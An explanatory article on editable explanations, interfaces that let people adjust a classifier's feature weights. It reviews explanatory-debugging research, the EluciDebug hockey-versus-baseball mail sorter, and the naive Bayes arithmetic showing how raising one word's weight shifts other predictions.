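# Editable explanations: interfaces that let people change how a classifier decides

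## What is an editable explanation?

An editable explanation is a display of how a computer model makes predictions, which a person can edit to change the model's later predictions. The models are mostly classifiers, programs that assign each item to one of a few classes, such as junk or not junk for an e-mail, or high or low risk for a patient. Many classifiers come with some explanation of how they work, such as a bar chart of the words that counted most or a short list of rules, and a research field called explainable AI (XAI) is devoted to producing these explanations. People can usually only read them, but when an explanation is editable, a person can drag a bar or rewrite a rule to change how the classifier handles the next message or patient.

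Editable explanations are appealing because people often know something that the data do not contain. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants mail from her colleague Bob to go to her sports folder whenever it mentions hockey. She has too few messages from Bob to train a classifier, and by the time she has enough, the hockey season may be over. Yet she could name the relevant words in a minute. She may choose them badly, though, and a mistaken edit affects every later message that contains the word. Much of the research on these interfaces is aimed at using people's knowledge while keeping their mistakes out of the classifier.

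### A program that sorts hockey from baseball

Kulesza and colleagues tested the idea on a smaller problem than Alice's, using a mail program with one folder for hockey and one for baseball. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of posts to online discussion groups. At the start, each sport's folder held five correct examples, and another 1,185 messages were in a folder named Unknown. The researchers chose two sports because fans of both write about players and teams, which makes the messages harder to sort.

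A *feature* is one piece of input that the classifier uses. In a medical classifier it might be the patient's age; here every feature is a word. *Feature importance* is how strongly a feature pushes a prediction towards one class. In the hockey program, the word "canadian" was about twice as likely to appear in a hockey message as in a baseball message, so it pushed the prediction towards hockey. The word "player" was about equally likely in both, so it hardly pushed the prediction either way.

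The program uses the words in a message to calculate a probability for each folder, then picks the folder with the higher probability. That probability is its *confidence*. If it calculates 70% for hockey and 30% for baseball, it puts the message in the hockey folder with a confidence of 70%. This is the model's own estimate and can be badly wrong, particularly when the model was trained on ten examples.

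*Training* is the step in which an algorithm sets the model's numbers from examples already labeled with the right answer. With only ten examples, coincidences can easily mislead it. If three of the five hockey posts happen to mention Tuesday and none of the baseball posts do, the trained model will count "Tuesday" as evidence of hockey. Anyone who looks at the word list will see immediately that this makes no sense.

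Testing whether a change to the model helps requires *held-out data*, which are examples used in neither training nor editing. A person who reads a message about an injured goalie and then adds "goalie" to the word list has fitted the model to that message, much as training would. The program will probably get that message right from then on, but that is poor evidence of how it will do on the next one.

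Kulesza and colleagues measured their participants' classifiers with the *F1 score*, which combines two simpler measures. Precision is the share of the messages in the hockey folder that belong there. Recall is the share of all the hockey messages that the program found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

If 50 of 100 held-out messages are about hockey and the program puts 40 messages in the hockey folder, 30 of them correctly, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. A program that filed one hockey message correctly and sent everything else to baseball would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.02 and an F1 of about 0.04.

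When a classifier makes a mistake, a person can correct its answer or its reasoning. *Label feedback* gives the classifier the right answer for one example, such as that a message is about hockey. *Feature feedback* specifies which features should matter and how much, such as that "goalie" is strong evidence of hockey and "Tuesday" is irrelevant. A person can give label feedback without understanding the model, but the label doesn't include the reason for the correction. When Alice moves Bob's hockey message to the sports folder, the correction doesn't show whether she moved it because of the topic or the sender, so the classifier may also put Bob's next message, about the project, in that folder. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism of label feedback in general, that it gives the user no direct control over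 which inputs the system relies on.

### One prediction or the whole model

A *local* explanation explains a single prediction. It might highlight "stanley" in a message as the main reason the message went to the hockey folder (the Stanley Cup is a hockey trophy). A *global* explanation describes the whole model, for instance by listing every word it uses with a bar for each. Local explanations are easier to take in because the evidence is in a message the person is already reading. However, *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who corrects a model case by case has trouble spotting an error common to all the cases.

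The difference between local and global explanations matters more when readers can edit them. Suppose the program files a message about the Toronto Blue Jays, a baseball team, under hockey because of the word "canadian", and the reader lowers the weight of that highlighted word. She may want the change to apply to this message only, to all messages about the Blue Jays, or to everything, but a local display doesn't show which messages her correction will affect. On a global list, the bar for "canadian" clearly applies to every message, but lowering it also weakens a useful clue in messages that are about hockey.

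Models also differ in how much of them people can read. A *glass-box model* has a decision rule that people can read in full, so the explanation is the model itself. The hockey program more or less qualifies, because it consists of word probabilities, the sizes of the two folders and a short formula that combines them. An *opaque model*, such as a large neural network, contains far too many numbers to read in full, so any readable explanation of it is an approximation. Chen and colleagues, for example, fit a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) to a neural network's behaviour and show people the tree.

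When a person edits a number on the screen, she changes the number that a glass-box model computes with, but with an opaque model she changes only a description of the model. A further procedure must then apply the edit to the network, and the part of the description she edited may already have been inaccurate.

The older term "black box" can be confusing here because writers often use it for any system that hides its workings from the user, even when only the interface hides them. In the hockey experiment, 37 of the 77 participants used a version that had no explanations and accepted only labels. Kulesza and colleagues call this version a black box, although the underlying model was the same readable kind.

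### What counts as editing

Here, an edit changes the model and its predictions in real time. When a person drags the bar for "canadian", messages change folders and confidence figures move while she is still looking. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003), Fails and Olsen required their image-classification tool to rebuild its classifier in one to three seconds, and considered a wait of minutes or hours no longer interactive. Speed matters partly because someone who makes twenty changes and sees the result the next morning cannot tell which change was the mistake.

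Most explanations are read-only. Teso and colleagues describe the people who receive them as "passive observers", without control over the system. Such an explanation may show that the classifier is putting messages in the hockey folder because they contain the word "Tuesday", but it gives the reader no way to change that.

A what-if tool lets people change a classifier's input, but not how the classifier decides. People can more easily mistake it for an editable explanation because they change something and see the screen respond. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents Google software that lets users alter the values of one data point, such as a person's age in an income classifier, and run the prediction again. The software needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs. The equivalent in the hockey program would be to delete "canadian" from a message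 and see whether the message moves to baseball. This is a good way to find out how much the word matters, but the program will still treat the word the same way in the next message.

The boundary is a little blurred. The What-If Tool also lets users move the classification threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. Moving it changes later decisions but not the scores. One interface can also offer both kinds of action. EluciDebug, the full version of the hockey program, shows how many messages contain a word while the person is still typing it, before they add it to the model.

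Overriding changes one outcome without changing the model. Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, a person overseeing a high-risk AI system should be able to decide "in any particular situation" to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The clause doesn't require the system to handle the next similar case differently. A single reversal is often enough, as when a doctor knows something unusual about one patient. When an error recurs, overriding it each time becomes a chore, and Chen and colleagues count the extra work of checking and overriding among the drawbacks of a model that disagrees with its user.

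The same user action can be an override or label feedback, depending on how the program responds. Dragging a message from the hockey folder to the baseball folder is an override if the program only moves the message, and label feedback if it also adds the message to its training examples.

### Where the idea came from

The interface half of the idea dates from the early 1980s, when most computer users still typed commands. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman looked at systems that users were enthusiastic about, such as full-screen text editors, video games and the VisiCalc spreadsheet. In all of them, the object of interest stayed in view, and people acted on it physically or with labelled buttons, in small, fast, reversible steps whose effects they saw at once. His favourite example was driving. A driver turns the wheel and sees the view of the road change, rather than typing LEFT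 30 DEGREES and then another command to check the car's position.

VisiCalc is perhaps the nearer ancestor, since changing one figure updated every total that depended on it. Shneiderman also warned that a graphic representation can mislead users, who grasp the analogy quickly and then draw wrong conclusions about what they can do with it. A draggable bar that only approximates an opaque model invites that error.

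Machine learning couldn't offer anything similar until training was fast. Ware, Frank and colleagues wrote about letting users build classifiers in *Interactive machine learning* (2000), and Fails and Olsen made the phrase popular with *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Their tool, Crayons, helped designers make image classifiers, such as one that finds hands in a camera picture. The designer paints a few pixels as skin and a few as background, checks how the classifier labels the rest, and paints over the mistakes. Fails and Olsen chose decision trees because neural networks took far too long to train.

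Painting a pixel is label feedback. Crayons computed about 175 features for each pixel, but it was deliberately designed so that people with no background in image processing could use it without knowing anything about those features. The drawback is that users of such a system have to build their *mental model*, their idea of how it works, from changes in its behaviour. Teso and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to anticipate which correction would help.

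Researchers still did not know whether ordinary users could offer useful feedback about features. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) gave 13 students from outside computer science printed e-mails from the energy company Enron. Each printout showed the folder that a classifier had chosen and an explanation of the choice. The students produced 331 criticisms and suggestions. Of these, 53% were about which features to use, typically words to add or drop, and another 12% were about changing a feature's weight.

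The researchers judged that existing methods could use roughly half of the students' feedback. Some of the rest depended on knowledge that no general-purpose classifier of the time had, such as the fact that Ken Lay was Enron's chief executive. The students also made mistakes. They disagreed with the classifier on 28% of the messages, and on 6% of the messages they were wrong and the classifier was right, judging by how the mail's original owner had filed it. The study was done on paper, so none of their suggestions changed a prediction. *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) followed up with an experiment on using such feedback in real time.

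Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) introduced the name "explanatory debugging" in *Explanatory Debugging*. They observe that a classifier trained on one person's data is a program that only this person can judge, because no specialist can repair every user's copy. Yet the user of a spam filter can only "scold" it and has no way to tell it why it was wrong. In explanatory debugging, the program shows the reasons for a prediction, the user corrects them, and the program immediately makes new predictions.

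Their prototype assigned category labels to passages of research transcripts. It accepted elaborate corrections, such as a rule that a question mark in one passage followed by "OK" in the next often signals that the speaker has gained information. In a trial with 74 people, one version of the prototype led to clearly better classifiers than label corrections alone. With the other three versions, many of the participants' changes made the classifiers worse.

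## What should the interface show, and what should it let people change?

The hockey program shows a bar for every word it uses, has an undo button, and marks each rise or fall in confidence with a small arrow. Kulesza and colleagues designed it in 2015 around seven principles. Three concern the explanation, which should be sound (true of the model) and complete (with nothing important left out) without overwhelming the reader. The other four concern corrections: people should be able to make them directly on the explanation, people should be able to undo them, the program should always apply them, and people should see the effect of each one, even when it is small.

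The same group had built two earlier prototypes, and several of the principles respond to trouble that people had with them.

### Trouble with two early prototypes

Before building their 2010 prototype, which labelled passages of research transcripts, Kulesza and colleagues tried the task on paper with nine psychology and human-computer interaction students. They told the students that a computer had chosen the labels, but a researcher had chosen them and the team had then changed 30% at random. The students based their suggested corrections on phrases and links between passages, although almost all believed that the computer relied on single keywords. After 20 minutes with printed explanations, seven of the nine thought that it used relationships between passages, so explanations could change people's mental models fairly quickly.

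The 74 people who later tried the software each used two of its four versions. All four gave the main reasons for each label and let people add their own. The basic version had little else. One version added detail about the model's logic, such as which missing words had counted as evidence and how many passages each rule affected. Another added detail about the results, with a pie chart of the program's confidence in each possible label and a bar comparing how often the person and the program had used each label. The fullest version had all of these features.

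Only the version with extra detail about results clearly beat label corrections. F1 rose by 18% on average, although individual results ranged from a 33% fall to a 204% rise. The fullest version contained the same charts but brought no significant gain. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that so many controls confused people into making harmful corrections. Participants particularly disliked the explanations about missing words, which one called "very confusing". Those explanations were accurate, because the model did treat a missing word as evidence. Even with a fairly simple model, then, showing people more of how it worked didn't reliably help them.

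Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, went further and showed people every word. Their e-mail program, like the hockey program, used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the evidence together. Each of the roughly 6,000 different words in the mail had a slider running from "Forbidden" to "Required" for a given folder, and moving a slider changed the predictions immediately. Twenty-two students with no computer science background had 40 minutes to sort Enron mail into five folders and improve the program's sorting. They worked in pairs so that they would talk through their reasoning.

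On average, a pair of students got stuck 29 times per session, while filing only about 16 messages. When they got stuck, 40% of the time they didn't know which word or message to adjust, and another 28% of the time they couldn't work out how a change affected the program's other predictions. Doubts about which way or how far to move a slider made up only 12% of cases. Pairs got stuck as often at the end as at the beginning, so practice didn't help. In a questionnaire afterwards, 16 of the 22 students mentioned difficulty telling which words mattered.

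This program already followed four principles similar to the later list: people could see and change the model's logic, the explanations did not oversimplify it, the model was simple enough to explain, and corrections took effect. None of these limited how much to show. Kulesza and colleagues added that limit in 2015, citing the students' struggle to find the right word as a reason to use fewer features.

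### Is it better to be sound or complete?

*Soundness* is how accurately an explanation describes the parts of the model it covers, and *completeness* is how much of the model it covers. A list of three of the hockey program's words, each with an accurate bar, is sound but incomplete. A list of all its words, with each bar shown only as "high" or "low", is complete but less sound.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately. Their music recommender chose artists based on 15 listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said after each song why they thought the program had picked it. To make an explanation less sound, the researchers described a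 single decision tree instead of the 100, or just one test on one feature, such as how danceable the song was. To make it less complete, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out items such as a flow chart of the whole process.

The researchers expected explanations with medium soundness and medium completeness to work best, but most people who got that combination had some of the poorest mental models. Three of the four best scores came from people whose explanations were as sound and complete as possible. Complete but unsound explanations came second on average, while sound but incomplete ones produced some of the worst scores. The three lowest trust ratings, however, came from people with complete but unsound explanations, one of whom couldn't see why the sheet kept giving loudness as the reason.

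So completeness seemed to matter more for understanding, and soundness for trust. With only four or five people in each group, this is weak evidence. The explanations were also read-only. If users find a full explanation too much trouble, the 2013 paper recommends giving up some soundness to keep completeness. That may be reasonable when people only read the explanation, but if they could edit it, they would be adjusting an approximation that the model doesn't use.

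A complete explanation doesn't guarantee that people take everything in. All 17 participants had a full list of the features that the recommender used, but each at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. Kulesza and colleagues saw something similar with the hockey program, which also takes the size of each folder into account. The display explained this with a bar graph, but people who had used this display averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about folder size.

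The main argument for soundness is that people who understand a model can control it better. In support, the 2015 paper cites a correlation between the quality of people's mental models and their ability to control a system as they wished. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), the source of that correlation, reports a narrower result. For five days, 62 people used an internet radio program that they could steer with ratings and with instructions, such as a preference for garage rock. About half had received an extra 15-minute lesson on how it chose songs. Those whose mental models improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers (R² = 0.07). The accuracy of a person's mental model had little relation to that answer or to satisfaction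 with the playlists. Both measures were opinions, since there is no correct playlist to compare with.

The hockey experiment provides more direct evidence. Across all 77 participants, those with better mental models tended to produce classifiers with higher F1 scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the participants who saw explanations also had more ways to correct the program, which may account for some of this correlation.

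The 2012 study is more convincing about how people come to understand a system. Those who took the extra lesson understood the program better than the others on the first day and still did on the fifth. Neither group improved significantly through use alone. But the group without the lesson became more confident, rating its understanding at 4.5 out of 7 at the start and 5.25 at the end. The radio program never showed its reasons, so these people had little chance to discover that they were wrong. The lesson did not make the program feel more demanding to use, and 22 of the 30 people who took it gained confidence in using computers, compared with 16 of the other 32.

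### When a model has 10,000 features

Text classifiers often use thousands of words. At one second per word, reading a list of 10,000 would take nearly three hours. Kulesza and colleagues discuss showing only the ten words that did most to separate the classes in each prediction, but object that this makes the explanation incomplete. Such a short list can also badly mislead readers.

Suppose a message contains 200 of the model's words and the two folders are the same size. The interface displays ten of those words, each twice as likely to appear in hockey messages as in baseball messages. Together they favour hockey by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. The other 190 words each favour baseball by only 1.04 to 1, but together they favour it by 1.04¹⁹⁰, or about 1,700 to 1. The program therefore puts the message in the baseball folder, although every displayed word favours hockey. A person who wants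 to correct this prediction will look for a mistake in the ten displayed words and won't find one.

A better solution is to shorten the model itself. In *feature selection*, the designer keeps only the most informative features and the model uses nothing else, so the list is both short and complete. However, Kulesza and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that selection relies on the training messages, so it will probably drop a word that is rare in them, even if that word would determine where a later message belongs. They concluded that people must be able to add their own words. They also noted that cutting thousands of words to a few hundred still leaves a lot to look through. EluciDebug, the hockey program, starts with only ten words, and people can add more.

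When a model needs many features to work well, a designer can reveal the detail in stages. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compares summaries with detailed explanations of the data behind a model. People who opened the details step by step took in much more than those who read summaries, and reported about the same mental load. People who saw the same details all at once did not give consistently better critiques than people who read only a summary. An editable word list could therefore show the most influential words first and the rest on request. Some people will never open the rest, though, and participants found summaries the most comfortable to use whether or not they were adequate.

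It also helps to tie an explanation to a particular prediction. In the 2013 music study by Kulesza and colleagues, people consulted the sheet about the current song during almost every song but seldom looked at the general flow chart. Yet half of those who did refer to the flow chart described the selection process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. The researchers suggest explaining the particular prediction first and letting people move to the general explanation when they want it.

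### Corrections that people can see and undo

In the 2015 paper, an explanation is *actionable* if people can make corrections on the explanation itself, rather than reading about a word in one part of the screen and then finding its control in another. One reason for this design is that reading an explanation takes effort, and people won't make that effort without some prospect of a benefit. According to Kulesza and colleagues, a 2012 study by Bunt, Lount and Lauzon found that people with no direct control over a program's reasoning had very little interest in explanations of any kind.

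Corrections should be reversible because some of them will make the classifier worse, as the 33% fall in the 2010 trial shows. An undo button may also encourage people to experiment and so learn how the model behaves. Undo is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is thin because Kulesza and colleagues did not compare versions with and without it. It also helps only people who notice that something has gone wrong.

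People need to see what each correction did, which is often very little. If a model has 6,000 words, changing the weight of one may not move any messages to another folder. One student in the 2011 study made "resume" a required word for the folder of job applications and then asked, "Why didn't it change it?" If the display also showed small changes in confidence, a student like this could see whether the edit had at least moved the predictions in the right direction. The 2010 results fit this idea, because the version that improved classifiers displayed confidence. But that version also had the bar comparing label frequencies, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two features.

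An edit can also change far more than the person intended. In the 2011 study by Kulesza and colleagues, a few adjustments sometimes sent dozens of messages to the wrong folder. The program highlighted the messages whose predictions had changed, but people still had difficulty judging whether the overall result was acceptable.

### Should every correction take effect?

The most debatable principle is that a program should always honour feedback. Kulesza and colleagues base it on research into a thermostat, from which they conclude that people stop giving feedback to a system that appears to ignore it. The same research shows that following feedback too closely also causes problems.

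Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 American households with a Nest, a thermostat that builds a weekly schedule from the temperature changes people make. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. One participant called the device "arrogant" because it changed the temperature chosen for that evening. Another had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting, and the thermostat treated this as a daily preference. He had been happy with the Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

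Turning down a thermostat is much like label feedback, because the device gets a correction without the reason for it. To work around this, several participants edited the learned schedule by hand, and one man erased it and then limited himself to three changes a day so that the device would learn from fewer stray adjustments. Yang and Newman propose "exception flagging", in which the system learns from every change except those a person marks as one-offs, though they acknowledge that people may not realise at the time that a change is an exception. Their participants were mostly affluent men interested in technology, and people with less patience for gadgets might flag even fewer exceptions.

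Editing a global explanation avoids some of this ambiguity, but the edit can still be wrong. One safeguard is to treat the edit as advice. The group's 2008 prototype combined the weight a person chose with the model's own estimate, which should limit the damage from a bad choice. But the result could be quite different from the weight the person had asked for, and people were frustrated that the program seemed to "disobey" them. Kulesza and colleagues therefore set each weight close to the person's choice in the 2011 program.

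Even a correct edit can do harm when examples are scarce. Some students in the 2011 study worked on one folder at a time, which temporarily gave that folder many more messages than the rest. The classifier then modeled the large folder well and the small ones poorly. A valid correction to a small folder could make its model even narrower, so that nearly all the remaining mail went to the large folder. Telling the students to choose words more carefully would not have helped, because their corrections were already valid.

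Kulesza and colleagues recognise that feedback can be hard to honour, for instance when a new label contradicts an old one, but they offer no general rule. In practice, their list leaves the person to catch bad edits by watching the predictions and using undo. This works for the messages she can see but protects future messages much less, because she has no held-out data to check against. A program could warn her or suggest a better value without overruling her. The students in the 2011 study would probably have welcomed this, since 42% of their requests for information were for concrete advice about what to change.

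### What a 2026 study adds

To study advice, Chen and colleagues gave 14 university students a simple editor for decision rules. In hour-long video calls, the students wrote rules to predict people's income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, they received a ready-made rule as a guide, and an indicator showed their own rule's accuracy as they worked.

Most of the students preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning, although the ready-made rules were more accurate. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". This preference doesn't mean that they knew something missing from the data. They were in their twenties and only one was studying medicine, so few can have had much experience of heart disease or the housing market. The instructions may also have encouraged them to put their own logic first, because the researchers asked them to write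 rules they understood and agreed with, as well as to raise the accuracy.

All 14 students produced rules for all three tasks, but many then got stuck. They often knew which features they wanted but didn't know where to set the thresholds. One asked what a normal resting blood pressure was. Others felt that a rule was incomplete but didn't know which branch to improve. One student abandoned her rules after four rounds of editing and started again. Students wanted suggestions that would improve their rules while keeping the basic structure.

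Chen and colleagues drew four guidelines from this:

- Present explanations in a format that people can write in, such as rules.
- Support rules that people write themselves, in terms that they or their field already use.
- Offer automated help, which may adjust a rule's thresholds or reorganise its branches.
- Limit that help, so that the result stays close to the person's own rule and doesn't become too complicated.

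The writable format is the older idea of an actionable explanation, and the limit on complexity repeats the warning against overwhelming people. In the 2015 approach, the program explains a model it has learned from data, and the person corrects the explanation. Under the 2026 guidelines, a person can also start with her own rule and have the program improve it, in which case the explanation has to make sense in her terms as well as be true of the model.

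Automated help fills the largest gap in the 2015 list, which lets people make a correction but doesn't help them choose one. It also modifies the principle of always honouring feedback. If a student writes that a resting blood pressure above 150 indicates heart disease, a program that follows her edit exactly would keep 150. A program with automated help might suggest 140 because that fits the data better, but the limits on help would stop it from replacing blood pressure with an unrelated feature. Chen and colleagues built CoExplain, a system that works this way and lets people request such changes.

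The 2026 guidelines do not mention undo or the display of small changes. Both matter more when a program helps with the editing, because people then have to check its edits as well as their own.

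## How does changing a word's importance change later predictions?

When a person using EluciDebug raises the bar that shows how important "ice" is to the hockey folder, the program adds imaginary occurrences of "ice" to that folder. It then predicts as if the hockey messages had mentioned ice more often than they did. The edit takes effect immediately, but it also changes how the program treats words the person didn't adjust.

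Teso and colleagues class EluciDebug among the methods in which a person adjusts a model's parameters directly. Users can work out by hand how an edit in EluciDebug changes a prediction. The effect of an edit is harder to follow in most of the other methods Teso and colleagues review, which alter the training data or add a penalty during training.

### What is on the screen

EluciDebug looks like an ordinary mail program, with a list of folders, a list of messages and the text of the selected message. A column beside the messages shows the program's confidence in each prediction. In the selected message, the program highlights the words the classifier uses, whether in the body, the subject line or the sender's name.

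Three more panels explain the predictions. The "Why" panel shows the selected message's words in a cloud, blue for hockey and green for baseball. The more strongly a word favours one sport, the larger it appears. Below the cloud, a bar graph compares the sizes of the two folders, and a final line shows how the words and the folder sizes combine to give the confidence. Another panel shows which messages contain a chosen word.

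The "Important words" panel lists every word in the model, each with a blue bar and a green bar. It is the only explanation people can edit, by adding a word, removing one, or dragging a bar up or down. Kulesza and colleagues also considered letting people resize words in the word cloud, but had not built this.

The program chooses its ten starting words by *information gain*, which measures how much knowing whether a message contains a word reduces uncertainty about which folder the message belongs in. The researchers were willing to show up to 50 words, but in their tests 50 words gave no better F1 score than ten.

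### From word counts to a prediction

The model is a *multinomial naive Bayes* classifier. It ignores the order of the words and uses only how often each one occurs. For a message d and a folder c, it calculates

Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the share of training messages in folder c, so a larger folder starts with an advantage. Pr(d | c) is the probability of finding this message's words in a message from that folder. Pr(d) is the same for both folders and only makes the two results add up to 100%.

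To get Pr(d | c), the program multiplies together the probabilities of the separate words:

Pr(d | c) = Pr(word 1 | c)^f₁ × Pr(word 2 | c)^f₂ × …

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the message. The multiplication relies on the "naive" assumption that, within a folder, each word occurs independently of the others. "Stanley" and "cup" usually occur together in hockey posts, but the model counts them as two separate pieces of evidence.

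The program estimates the probability of each word from the training messages:

Pr(word | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words in the model. The *smoothing term*, p, is a small extra count, usually 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that without p, a word that has never occurred in a folder has a probability of zero there, and multiplying by zero cancels all the other evidence. A single word that occurs only in the baseball folder could then rule out hockey for a message otherwise full of hockey terms.

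### Dragging the bar for "ice"

EluciDebug also uses p to let a person change how important a word is to a folder. Each word has a separate p for each folder, and dragging the word's bar upwards increases it. A black line on the bar still marks the value the model calculated, so the person can see how far she has moved the bar from it.

Suppose the model has only three words, "goal", "player" and "ice", and the two folders contain equal numbers of messages. The words occur 3, 4 and 1 times in the hockey folder, and 1, 6 and 1 times in the baseball folder. With p = 1 for every word, each folder's total is 3 + 8 = 11. Because "ice" has occurred once in each folder, the model doesn't treat it as evidence for either. A hockey fan knows that "ice" suggests hockey, and drags the word's hockey bar up until p is 5.

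| Word | Baseball probability | Hockey probability before the edit | Hockey probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 2/11 | 4/11 | 4/15 |
| player | 7/11 | 5/11 | 5/15 |
| ice | 2/11 | 2/11 | 6/15 |

Suppose a message contains only two of the listed words, "player" and "ice". Before the edit, the hockey product is 5/11 × 2/11 = 10/121 and the baseball product is 7/11 × 2/11 = 14/121. The folders are equal in size, so the probability of hockey is 10 / (10 + 14), or 41.7%. After the edit, the hockey product is 5/15 × 6/15, or about 0.133, while the baseball product is still 14/121, or about 0.116. The probability of hockey rises to 53.5%, and the message moves to the hockey folder, as the fan intended.

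The same edit does something else to messages that don't mention ice:

| Listed words in the message | Hockey before | Hockey after |
|---|---|---|
| ice | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| player, ice | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| player | 41.7% | 34.4% |
| goal, player | 58.8% | 43.4% |

The prediction for a message that contains only "player" moves further towards baseball, and a message with "goal" and "player" now goes to the baseball folder instead of the hockey folder, even though the fan said nothing about either word. If the second message is about hockey, the program sorted it correctly before and now gets it wrong.

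### Why the other words lose ground

The probabilities of all the words in a folder must add up to 100%, so raising the probability of "ice" lowers those of the other words. Changing p for "ice" from 1 to 5 raises the hockey total from 11 to 15, so the program divides the hockey counts for "goal" and "player" by 15 instead of 11. Each occurrence of either word then multiplies the odds of hockey by an extra factor of 11/15, or about 0.73.

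This can affect even messages that mention ice. Take a message with "goal" twice, "player" once and "ice" once. The single "ice" now multiplies the odds of hockey by 2.2, but "goal" and "player" count for less than before, and that loss outweighs the gain from "ice". The probability of hockey falls from 74.1% to 71.3%, although the fan meant the edit to raise it.

EluciDebug would show her these changes, but she could easily misread them. It gives a message a grey background when its predicted folder changes, so she could spot the message with "goal" and "player". The message with only "player" was already in the baseball folder, and the classifier's confidence in that prediction rises from 58.3% to 65.6%. EluciDebug marks the rise with a green arrow, even if the message is really about hockey and the classifier has become more confident in a wrong prediction.

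How serious this is depends on the edited word's share of the folder's total. In the example, "ice" goes from 18% of the hockey total to 40%, which leaves much less for the other words. If a word in a longer list went from 0.1% to 0.3%, its probability would triple and the others would hardly change. EluciDebug's lists were fairly short. A typical list ended with about 36 words, judging by the average numbers of words that people added and removed in the 2015 experiment.

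Edits to the two folders can also offset each other. If the fan raises a baseball word too, so that the baseball total grows from 11 to 15, an untouched word favours hockey or baseball exactly as much as it did at the start. People who finish all their hockey edits before starting on baseball will see the largest temporary distortions.

The e-mail program that Kulesza and colleagues built in 2011 used a different kind of naive Bayes, which estimates how likely a message in a folder is to contain each word. Those probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, so raising the one for "ice" doesn't change the one for "player". However, the model also counts missing words as evidence. If a person raises the chance that a hockey message mentions ice from 20% to 40%, the chance that it doesn't falls from 80% to 60%, so the model rates every message without the word as less likely to be about hockey.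 This penalty applies only once per message, and only to messages without "ice", which is closer to what the fan meant. But it depends on a missing word counting against a folder, an idea that people in the group's earlier trial found very confusing.

Dragging a word's importance down has a more limited effect than dragging it up. Kulesza and colleagues spell out the calculation only for upward drags, but if p can't be negative, the lowest it can go is 0, and the counts from the training messages remain. Setting p to 0 for "player" in baseball lowers its probability only from 63.6% to 60%. A person who thinks a word is irrelevant can delete it from the model, which removes all its influence.

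### Keeping the edit strong as labels arrive

A person using EluciDebug can also label messages, which the program adds to its training examples. Her earlier edits then gradually lose influence, because F grows with every label while p stays fixed.

Suppose the fan labels messages until the hockey counts are ten times as large, at 30, 40 and 10. If p for "ice" stayed at 5, the word's hockey probability would fall from 40% to about 17%. Without her edit it would be about 13%, so her correction would have lost most of its effect even though she hadn't moved the bar.

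To prevent this, the program recalculates p whenever a label changes the counts. It keeps the ratio of p to F constant for the word, and the ratio of the sum of p to the sum of F constant for the folder. In this case, p for "ice" becomes 50 and the sum of p becomes 70, so the hockey probability of "ice" is still (50 + 10) / (70 + 80) = 40%. The edit now multiplies the word's count instead of adding a fixed number of imaginary occurrences.

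The ratio rule follows from the principle that the program should always honour feedback, and it has the same weakness. If the person makes a bad guess about "ice", the guess keeps its strength however many messages she labels, until she notices it and moves the bar back. With a fixed p, a few hundred labelled messages would gradually correct the guess.

The two ratios can also conflict. Suppose the next hockey message adds one more "ice" and no other listed word. Keeping the word's ratio means raising its p from 5 to 10. But the hockey counts now add up to 9, and keeping the folder's ratio of 7 to 8 requires all the p values to total 7.875, so the p values for "goal" and "player" would have to be negative. The rule works exactly only when the counts grow in proportion, and the 2015 paper doesn't explain what the program does otherwise.

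### Words the folder has never contained

The rule has a more basic problem when F is zero. If the fan adds "goalie", which appears in none of the five hockey messages, and raises its p to 5, this works at first because the formula treats the word as if it had occurred five times. But when she labels her next message, the program has to preserve a ratio of 5 to 0, which is undefined.

If the program calculated p as a multiple of F, p would be 0 for as long as F was 0. The hockey probability of "goalie" would also be 0, so no message that mentioned a goalie could go to the hockey folder, the opposite of what she asked for. A sensible program would leave p unchanged until the word appeared in a labelled message. Even then it would need a new rule for choosing the multiplier, because there is no earlier ratio to restore. Kulesza and colleagues don't discuss this case, though it probably arose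 often in their experiment, where people added dozens of words to a model that had started with ten messages. It also matters for editable explanations in general, because a person's knowledge should be most useful when a word is missing from the data.

Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, used a simpler rule that avoids the problem. His program, DUALIST, suggests words in a column for each class, and people click on those that belong there or type in their own. Each click adds 50 to the word's p, which is normally 1, even if the word hasn't appeared in a labelled document. The extra count loses influence as labels accumulate, so DUALIST lacks the permanence that EluciDebug is designed to guarantee.

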